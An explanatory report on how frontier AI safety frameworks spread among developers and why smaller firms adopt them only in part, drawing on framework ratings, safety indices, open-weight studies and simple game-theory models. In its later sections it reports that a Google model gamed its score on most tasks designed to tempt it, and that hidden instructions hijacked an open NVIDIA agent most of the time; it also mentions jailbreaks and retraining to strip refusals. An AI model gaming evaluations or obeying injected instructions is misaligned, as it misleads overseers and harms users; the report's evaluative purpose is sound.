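# How safety practices spread among AI developers, and why smaller firms adopt them only in part

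## What is the dominant safety norm among AI developers, and what does it mean to adopt part of it?

Frontier AI developers train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Since 2023, a growing number of them have published policies on severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out damaging cyberattacks or acting outside its developer's control. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out how a developer identifies such risks, how it tests its most capable models for them and what protections it will put in place. The leading companies share a common practice made up of these frameworks, the tests, the safeguards and some outside review, and outside assessors now measure other developers against it. Many of those other developers follow only part of it. Whether partial adoption can last depends largely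 on what a firm gains and loses by sharing a practice with others. The firm gains because others can understand, check and trust what it does, but it has to spend money and staff time, accept delays and sometimes lose sales.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. A clear example is the rule on biological and chemical weapons in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this rule in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

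The rule starts from a capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model "High" in this area when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Developers test for this by, for example, asking the model questions written by biologists and comparing its answers with those of experts. A careless test underrates a model, so OpenAI also commits to drawing out the model's full ability. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must secure its weights during development, because a thief who had these numbers, which make up the trained model, could run it without any protections. OpenAI also must not release the model until it has strong enough safeguards against misuse. The next level is "Critical", for a model that could, for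 instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, the safeguards must already work during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

There are two thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds the same sequence in most frameworks. The developer first establishes whether the model has the dangerous ability, then decides whether it is safe enough to release with its safeguards on. A test can answer the first question, at least roughly. The second requires judgement, and the developer makes that judgement about its own product. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the decision, but the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to remove that power.

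Rules like this have changed what companies do. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger security, access controls and real-time monitoring on new models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). They did so because their tests had failed to rule out that the models could help to make biological weapons, even though the tests had not proved it.

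METR divides the frameworks into nine elements and counts how many of twelve published policies contain each. Its December 2025 figures appear here alongside those from its March 2025 edition.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities that call for new protections | 9 | 9 |
| Weight security | Protect the model's weights from theft | 11 | 11 |
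| Deployment safeguards | Limit misuse of a released model | 11 | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready | 8 | 9 |
| Halting development | Stop building the model in the same case | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test so as not to underrate the model | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of tests | State when and how often tests take place | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up oversight inside and outside the company | 10 | 12 |
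| Updates | Revise the policy from time to time | 12 | 12 |

All twelve developers promise some safeguards, some oversight and periodic revision. Far fewer set conditions for halting a model's development or commit to testing it as hard as a determined user would. The counts changed within nine months, as Cohere added deployment safeguards and NVIDIA added a condition for halting development. The number of developers with commitments on when to test stayed at nine because Meta added one and xAI dropped its own. A firm that has adopted part of the norm can later adopt more of it or abandon some of what it adopted.

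### How the norm arose, and in what sense it dominates

METR proposed safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that included publishing such a framework, and four more signed later. By March 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, and in December 2025 METR still counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also includes the other eight. Six (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued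 a policy for AI that runs on its devices.

METR's count of twelve has probably risen since. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed at Seoul, published a risk policy, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Adding it brings the count to thirteen, though a full recount for 2026 could well find more.

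DeepSeek's policy has the familiar if-then form, but its thresholds are unusual because they depend on how a model compares with the best open and closed models. DeepSeek is known for open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and the policy mainly governs when it will release weights. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek assigns a model one of three levels in each area of risk. A model at the lowest level is weaker than the best open models, and DeepSeek may publish it after routine checks. A model that matches the best open models but trails the best closed ones needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model equals or beats the leading closed systems in any one area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety. If it cannot, it may delay the release, substitute another version or restrict particular abilities.

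These levels depend on what rivals have already built, so the same ability can drop from the top level to the bottom as rivals advance. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways a developer can measure risk. It can use a fixed standard, which may put it at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, or it can use the risk that other models already pose as a baseline, which lets the accepted level of danger gradually rise. Under the second approach, a firm's safety requirements depend partly on what its competitors do.

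Whether the norm is dominant depends on whether that means most firms follow it or the firms that matter most do. The case that most firms follow it is weak. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. This evidence is limited because the period begins two years before the first framework existed, a company may test without publishing, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable number for American firms. Still, none of the nine had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, and such testing is close to the core of the norm.

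The case that safety frameworks are the dominant norm is much stronger when larger developers are given more weight. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have one. Having a framework is also no longer purely voluntary for some of the leading firms, because California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (The National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

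The same law provides one way to define a small developer. It reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, puts at roughly five to eight companies. For the spread of safety practices, though, revenue matters less than a firm's share of frontier development and the resources it can spare for safety work, and a smaller developer has little of either. Even so, size is a poor predictor of conduct. Alibaba and Tencent, both very large companies, are among the nine Chinese developers with so few published results. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has seven of METR's nine elements in its policy, while NVIDIA has five. Limited means may explain why a start-up leaves out an expensive test, but they cannot explain the same omission at a company the size of Alibaba.

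### Three ways to adopt part of a norm

The simplest form of partial adoption is to adopt fewer components. In December 2025, Cohere's framework contained four of METR's nine elements (weight security, deployment safeguards, accountability and updates) and specified no capability thresholds. A developer may also adopt a single safeguard. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that is not on METR's list, removed cyber-related data from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 to limit the model's hacking ability, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

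A developer can instead keep a component but weaken it. xAI's framework has capability thresholds, and METR also credits it with conditions for halting deployment. But the framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Counting elements gives xAI full marks on both points, so a count cannot measure how fully a firm has adopted the norm.

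A firm can also adopt the norm only on paper, by accepting a commitment and not acting on it. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the French company Mistral both signed the Seoul pledge, but by June 2026 neither had published the framework it had promised. Anyone can see that a framework is missing, but once one exists, it is much harder to tell whether the firm follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of the twelve published policies, concludes that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to determine whether the companies have kept them. From outside, a firm that faithfully keeps a weak rule can look the same as one that ignores a strong rule.

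An industry can also adopt a norm in part, when some firms adopt it and others do not. This is different from each firm adopting part of the norm, though both can produce the same total. Suppose there are ten developers and the norm has nine elements. If five developers adopt every element and five adopt none, the industry is divided, with forty-five of a possible ninety adoptions. The total is the same in a diluted industry, where five developers adopt four elements each and the other five adopt five each. But half the firms in the divided industry can fully understand and check one another's work, while perhaps no two firms in the diluted one can, since each may have kept different elements. A model in which every firm adopts the whole norm or none of it can describe the divided industry but not the diluted one.

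### Games, equilibria and stability

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to adopt a common practice, such as running the same test for dangerous capabilities and reporting the results in the same format. Adoption costs a firm 1. If both adopt, each gains 3, because each can read and check the other's results and customers can compare them. A firm that adopts alone still pays 1 and gains nothing. The numbers are invented, and applying them to AI developers is only an illustration. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

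| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A does not adopt** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a state in which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. This game has two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes: both adopt, where leaving would lower a firm's payoff from 2 to 0, and neither adopts, where adopting alone would lower it from 0 to −1. This is a coordination game because each firm wants to do what the other does. Both firms prefer joint adoption, but they can remain stuck without it because neither expects the other to adopt.

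A free-rider problem looks similar to the coordination game, but the practice benefits every firm whether or not it adopts, for instance by reducing the chance of an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. Each adopter pays 3 and creates a benefit of 2 for itself and 2 for the other firm. If both adopt, each ends with 1. If only A adopts, A ends with −1 and B with 2. Each firm is better off by 1 if it doesn't adopt, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore that neither adopts and both get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get if both adopted. A credible assurance that the other firm will adopt is enough to make a firm adopt in the coordination game, but in the free-rider problem only a penalty or a reward will.

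An equilibrium is stable if the industry returns to it after a few firms change their choice. Take the coordination game again, with many identical firms that deal with one another at random, and let *p* be the share that adopts. A firm's expected gain from adopting is then 3*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is one third. No firm gains by switching at that share, so it is an equilibrium, called interior because some firms adopt and some do not. It is unstable because if a few more firms adopt, the gain becomes positive and the rest follow, while if a few stop, the gain becomes negative and the other adopters stop too. One third is therefore the tipping point between the two stable equilibria, called corners, where all firms adopt or none do.

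On this simplest account, an industry in which only some firms adopt should be moving toward a state where either all of them do or none do. AI developers have been mixed in this way since 2023. Either they are still moving toward one of those outcomes, or something the game leaves out, such as differences between the firms, keeps them mixed.

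## How much of the norm have smaller developers adopted?

Smaller developers have adopted little of the norm, although several very large companies have adopted no more. The evidence comes from ratings of published frameworks, experts' grades for whole companies, and studies of what developers write about their open-weight models. These sources cover different firms, and most leave out the smallest developers.

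### Scores for twelve published frameworks

The most detailed measurement is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It scores each of the twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria, which SaferAI took from older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted into four dimensions of equal weight. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% on one it addresses in part and 100% on one where it could hardly do better. Wording also affects the score, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

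Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 of the United Arab Emirates (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%. These low scores are weak evidence of slow diffusion, because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI developer meets. SaferAI's "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every criterion, is a better guide. It is 54%, three times the median.

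| Dimension | Median firm | Best single firm | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides about risk, who may object, who audits the decision and what the board sees. G42 scores 90% for its management risk committee, and no other firm scores above 25% on that criterion. Anthropic scores 75% for having an executive responsible for its policy, while eight firms score zero. Seven of the twelve firms score zero on internal audit. These practices need no scientific advance, since banks and nuclear operators have long had such committees, officers and audits. SaferAI therefore suggests that the governance gap may be an adoption problem. Low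 scores in risk analysis may have a different cause. The highest is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to set a measurable limit on acceptable risk for a frontier model, so firms have no method to copy.

Part of the gap, though, comes from the way SaferAI calculates the ceiling. Suppose one firm scores 100% on the first of two criteria and 0% on the second, and another firm does the reverse. Both score 50% overall and the ceiling is 100%, although neither firm is behind the other. With twelve firms and 65 criteria, some gap would appear even among equally careful companies. But SaferAI uses the same calculation for all four dimensions, so the method alone does not explain why governance stands out. The governance gap does show that ignorance is not the main obstacle. Adoption still has a drawback for a company's leadership, which gives up some freedom to decide when it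 appoints an independent auditor or a risk officer with real authority.

The twelve firms have also adopted different parts of the norm. Amazon gives the fullest account of how it secures its models. Naver promises new tests every three months, or whenever performance rises sixfold. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top scorer is outside the five companies that SaferAI counts as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The industry looks more like the diluted one in the earlier example than the divided one. The most widely shared governance provision is a protocol for deciding whether a model may go ahead, and ten of the twelve firms score at least 50% on it.

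Those 16 criteria may mean that the leaders have something to learn from other firms. They may also mean that a firm whose models are far from a dangerous threshold can promise a great deal because it won't have to keep the promise soon. G42's third place also calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework.

SaferAI scored only the written frameworks, so it underrates firms with sound but unwritten practices and overrates firms that break their commitments. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The scores also predate February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with one that drops its unilateral pledge to pause.

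The order of two firms can depend on how adoption is measured. Magic ranks ahead of NVIDIA in METR's count of elements but behind it in SaferAI's scores, because Magic covers more topics in less detail. The median of 18% includes only firms that published a framework. If the six Seoul signatories without one are counted as zero, the median falls to 13.5%.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute assesses what companies do as well as what they promise. For the latest edition of its index, Summer 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the domains closest to their own field. The institute then averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

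| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
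| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Information sharing has spread furthest, in that no company fails it. Existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people, has spread least. But the leaders do badly there too, so other firms have little to imitate. Risk assessment is a better measure of adoption because the leaders have an established practice. Their grades there, converted back into points, average 2.3, compared with 0.3 for the other six companies. No other domain has a wider gap.

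Risk assessment includes testing for dangerous capabilities, which is central to the norm. Five of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) reported such tests for biological and chemical weapons on the models the institute examined. The same five had published frameworks by June, and DeepSeek's December policy makes a sixth. The five companies' tests differ a good deal in depth. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on laboratory troubleshooting and the design of proteins and DNA sequences, and brought in outside evaluators. xAI reported narrower tests of Grok 4.1, covering knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, and its report assigns the model no risk level.

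Z.ai's use of CyberGym shows that a developer can adopt a test without using it to assess risk. CyberGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real software, and Anthropic uses it in assessing cyber risk. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on the benchmark, but it presented the score as a measure of ability and did not judge the danger, so the institute did not count the result as risk assessment.

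Other practices are rarer. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, and only Anthropic had released both the standing instructions its models receive and a specification of how they should behave. No company had tested the models in the index with a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that compares what people can do with and without the model's help. Independent review of a company's own safety evaluations is nearly absent, even among the leaders. Firms have generally been more willing to write policies than to let outsiders check their work. Signing a pledge is easier still, and even xAI and NVIDIA, which both score poorly with SaferAI, were among the six signatories of a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

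The gap between the leaders and the rest grew over half a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) covered eight of the same companies. Since then, the average grade of the top three has barely moved, from 2.35 to 2.32, while that of the other five has fallen from 1.08 to 0.84. Some of this may come from changes in the grading, since the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Anthropic and OpenAI also dropped from B to C+ in risk assessment, which could mean that the panel had become stricter or that the problem had become harder.

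The grades depend partly on reviewers' own standards, because the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain. Alibaba Cloud's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D- although the company still had no framework, and the panel gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. Ratings also depend on the evidence considered. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments. The institute also considers tests and research, and it puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

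Domestic regulation explains some of the missing documents behind Chinese firms' low grades. National rules in China require providers to register their algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-made content, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 5% of its turnover. Companies also tend to follow technical standards that are formally voluntary, because regulators refer to them when judging compliance. A Chinese developer therefore has less reason to publish pledges of its own, and what it files with a regulator may never become public. The institute briefed its reviewers on all this, but it also found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. A firm can obey Chinese law in full without ever testing whether its model helps to make a biological weapon, so compliance does not make up for the missing tests.

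### Developers that publish their weights

Some of the leading developers' safety practices do not work for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, however, they can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A fair measure of adoption by open-weight developers therefore has to include other safeguards.

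In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) identify five kinds of safeguard that have distinct value for open-weight models. Among organisations that had released a foundation model in 2025, they selected the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They then checked which of the safeguards appear in the technical report for each organisation's most downloaded model.

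| Safeguard | What the developer does | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | Removes harmful material from the training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering tests | Retrains the model as an attacker would, then measures what it can do | 1 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | Trains the model so that safeguards survive such retraining | 0 of 10 |
| Staged deployment | Widens access in steps before releasing the weights | 0 of 10 |
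| Provenance | Marks or traces models to follow their spread | 0 of 10 |

Even data curation, a comparatively common safeguard, often gets little space in developers' reports. IBM gave it a whole section, but Alibaba and Google gave it no more than three sentences each, and the reports from DeepSeek, Z.ai, LG and an academic group do not mention it. Moonshot later used this safeguard too, when it removed cyberattack data.

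As Casper and colleagues warn, a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. The zeros also have different causes. Known methods of tamper-resistant training fail after a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, so developers have no proven method to adopt. Tampering tests, however, can be done. OpenAI ran them on its gpt-oss models before release and described the results in a separate paper. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the ten developers that report no such tests, though all three have frontier safety frameworks. Apparently, a company can follow the norm for its main products and drop much of it for the models it gives away.

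A larger study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examined what developers tell people who download their models. It analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, and 75.2% of the models had fields specific to safety. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. This share excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, because Alibaba has a usage policy for them but their cards do not refer to it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would raise the share to about 40%.

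The researchers also counted safety-related keywords on each card and compared the count with the model's downloads. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. The count depended instead on the developer, with many such terms on cards from Meta and Google and few on cards from Qwen. Developers evidently do not disclose more because a model is downloaded more. The result is less precise than a sample of 500 models might suggest, because a developer tends to write all its cards in one style and the sample contains far fewer developers than models. Keywords are also a crude measure, since a card that warns of possible harmful content adds to the count even if it describes no test.

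Tests of the models themselves give a partly different picture. Late in 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures how models behave as autonomous agents, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of its results. Open-weight models generally did worse. Attackers who hid instructions in the material a model was reading took over an open NVIDIA model 94.3% of the time, against 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gamed its score on 62.8% of the tasks designed to tempt models to do so, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A single grade for Google would hide the fact that it had one of the best results on one test and one of the worst on another. These tests measure ordinary reliability more than the severe risks that frameworks address, so they are only an indirect check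 on adoption.

### Does size explain adoption?

Some evidence fits the idea that small firms adopt less because they have less to spend. The five companies that SaferAI treats as capability leaders average 25% on its criteria, while the other seven average 15%. Magic and Cohere, both start-ups, are among the bottom three. Three leading developers also score far above the rest on the institute's index, and the detailed testing behind their grades requires specialist staff and outside partners.

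But the exceptions are large companies. Meta has far more money than most AI developers but scores 1.32 out of 4.3. Alibaba scores 0.87, and xAI, which builds models near the frontier, scores 0.65. In SaferAI's governance dimension, Google DeepMind (12%), Meta (15%) and xAI (16%) score below the median, while G42 scores 38%. Microsoft and Amazon, which have had boards and auditors for decades, score only 25% and 21%. Anthropic was much smaller than Google when it wrote the policy that SaferAI ranked first.

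The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, rates how much companies disclose about their main models. In the 2025 edition, the image company Midjourney and the much larger xAI both scored 14 out of 100, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, although it has published no frontier safety framework. Disclosing information about data and computing power is therefore a separate practice from managing severe risks.

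Location is no better an explanation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the three companies with failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe. Mistral, which finished last, is based in the European Union, where AI regulation is comparatively strict. Its rank may understate its safety practices, because a developer can satisfy the EU's code of practice by giving its framework to regulators without publishing it. But the institute's reviewers also marked Mistral down for weak results on safety benchmarks and for leaders who play down frontier risks.

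Changes within a single company are perhaps the best evidence that size is not the main cause. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither move resulted from a matching change in the company's resources. Meta had run more evaluations, and reviewers noticed a different attitude to advanced risks after a change of leadership. For the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lost it some credit, and reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team. Resources probably limit which tests a firm can afford, but its leaders have a great deal of choice within that limit.

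These comparisons cannot establish how much of the norm small developers have adopted, because both rankings cover only selected companies. SaferAI scored only firms that had published a framework, and the institute chose mainly firms with highly capable models. The sample that Chae and colleagues studied extends to smaller developers, since anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face. When they grouped the model cards by the similarity of their text, several developers formed distinct clusters, each with its own way of documenting models. The remaining developers showed no common pattern.

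## What does a smaller developer gain and pay by joining the common practice?

In the coordination game, adopters gained because they could read one another's results and customers could compare those results. A shared practice can also bring a firm warnings from other developers and make its documents easier for regulators to read. These are the communicative benefits of a safety practice, the benefits a firm gets because others use or recognise the same practice. How much a smaller developer can benefit in this way depends on who controls access to these benefits.

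### Warnings that only members receive

The most concrete example is an information-sharing agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can report flaws in their safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. They can also warn one another about people who try to break into or manipulate their models, and describe dangerous abilities they have found, such as skill at hacking or developing biological weapons.

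If one company discovers a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the same prompt may well work on other companies' models. If it shares the prompt, the others can test it and fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. A member therefore gains more when more of the others look for flaws, and when they describe them in terms it can use.

It is hard to tell how much the members have gained in practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have shared collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. But the update gives no count of warnings and no example of an attack that a warning prevented. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting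 Government Notifications* (2025) had found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear.

A firm must join the Frontier Model Forum to receive these warnings. A 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It needs a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years.

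A developer could be most of a year behind the leaders and still meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability condition. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A model released in December 2026 would have to beat those that were already in wide use in December 2025. A firm whose models fall short of that standard would not qualify, however carefully it tested them.

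This condition determines whether the members' privileges encourage other firms to adopt the norm. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the warnings are worth 3 to a firm and the safety practices required for membership cost it 1. A firm that already has a frontier model gains 2 by adopting the practices and joining, so keeping the warnings from outsiders rewards it for adopting. A firm without a frontier model would lose 1 by adopting the practices, because it still wouldn't receive the warnings. It can read the Forum's public reports whether or not it adopts, so its access to information gives it no reason to do so.

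The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". The effect on adoption will depend on the terms. If non-members must first publish a framework or run certain tests to get access, more firms will have a reason to adopt these practices. Sharing without conditions would weaken that incentive, but it may still prevent more harm, because a firm with few security researchers of its own probably has the most to learn from others' discoveries.

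The channel is a threat to some developers. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies also use the Forum to detect distillation, in which a firm trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models without permission. A Chinese developer therefore has reason to doubt that the Forum's members would share information freely with it, and reason to be wary of telling them much. The American firms share little about distillation even with one another, because they are unsure how much antitrust law allows.

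### A code that any provider can sign

In the European Union, far more firms can benefit from a standard way to show that they meet their legal duties. The AI Act places these duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and since July 2025 those companies have been able to use a voluntary code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code's three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, a provider fills in a form that documents its model. The Copyright chapter covers the policy a provider needs to comply with EU copyright law. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, and it describes how to manage the systemic risks from those models.

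Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the code. The Commission promises that they will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must persuade the regulator that their own methods are good enough.

The gain from a regulator's recognition depends much less on what other developers do. A developer that signed the EU code alone would still find it easier to deal with the Commission, whereas a lone adopter in the coordination game gained nothing. A small firm can therefore have a reason to adopt a recognised practice before its competitors do.

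By September 2026, 21 companies had signed all three chapters of the code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Mistral and Pleias. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta signed none of the chapters, arguing that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, August 2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and NVIDIA are also missing from the list. The list is shorter than the 26 names Kroet counted at the start.

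These signatures are a poor measure of safety practice. A start-up with a modest model can sign all three chapters without taking on any testing for severe risks, because the safety chapter does not apply to it. Meta, which did not sign, scores well above xAI and Mistral on the Future of Life Institute's index, although xAI signed the safety chapter and Mistral signed all three. A signature shows which route to compliance a company has chosen, possibly for reasons that have little to do with how it manages risk.

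The code's value also depends on enforcement. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act's original timetable gave the Commission the power to fine providers of general-purpose models a year later. By December 2026, it had held that power for only four months. According to Kroet, a fine can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore 3% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, but 75% for one with a turnover of €20 million. A regulator would be unlikely to fine a small company so heavily, but legal certainty is worth more to a firm that a single bad decision could ruin.

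### What adoption costs

Many safety practices cost about the same however much a firm sells. If a set of dangerous-capability tests cost a hypothetical $3 million a year, it would use up 10% of the revenue of a company that sells $30 million and 0.01% for one that sells $30 billion. A developer also needs someone who understands biological weapons to judge whether a model's answers would help to make one, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. These fixed costs explain why the burden is uneven, but its actual size is uncertain because there are few public figures for what developers spend on such work.

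Shared safety practices can also be cheaper to adopt. Experts need a long time to write a good set of test questions on biology, but a second firm can reuse the questions at almost no cost. The Frontier Model Forum's datasets could save a smaller developer much of this expense, if it could get them. The developer would still have to pay people to run the tests and interpret the results.

A serious review process will also sometimes delay a release. The delay can lose a market leader more money, but it is more likely to leave a smaller developer with no reason to release the model at all. A leader that waits two months may still have the best model. A smaller developer's model may be the best at its price for only a short period, and the same delay could use up most of it.

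A safeguard can also make the product less capable. When Moonshot removed cyberattack data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the data cut the new model's improvement by about a sixth.

That loss matters commercially, because people who defend computer systems need to find the same weaknesses as people who attack them. But Moonshot's model still ranked first among open-weight models on a general index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The safety gain was also limited, since a model that scores 81% can still do a great deal of damage.

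Moonshot's choice had little to do with communicative benefit. A firm can remove data from a training set whether or not others do, and outsiders can hardly check that it has done so. A smaller developer can evidently adopt a burdensome practice for reasons other than the value of sharing it with other firms, perhaps to protect its reputation or avoid trouble with a government.

### When a small firm relies on its supplier

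Many small companies build products on a larger company's model instead of training a frontier model themselves, and they can leave some of the safety work to that company. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this arrangement as a game between one provider and several identical firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety work to add, and finally the firms compete for customers.

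The model covers everyday accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears the cost, and in the main version of the model the provider bears none of it directly. The provider cares about safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model.

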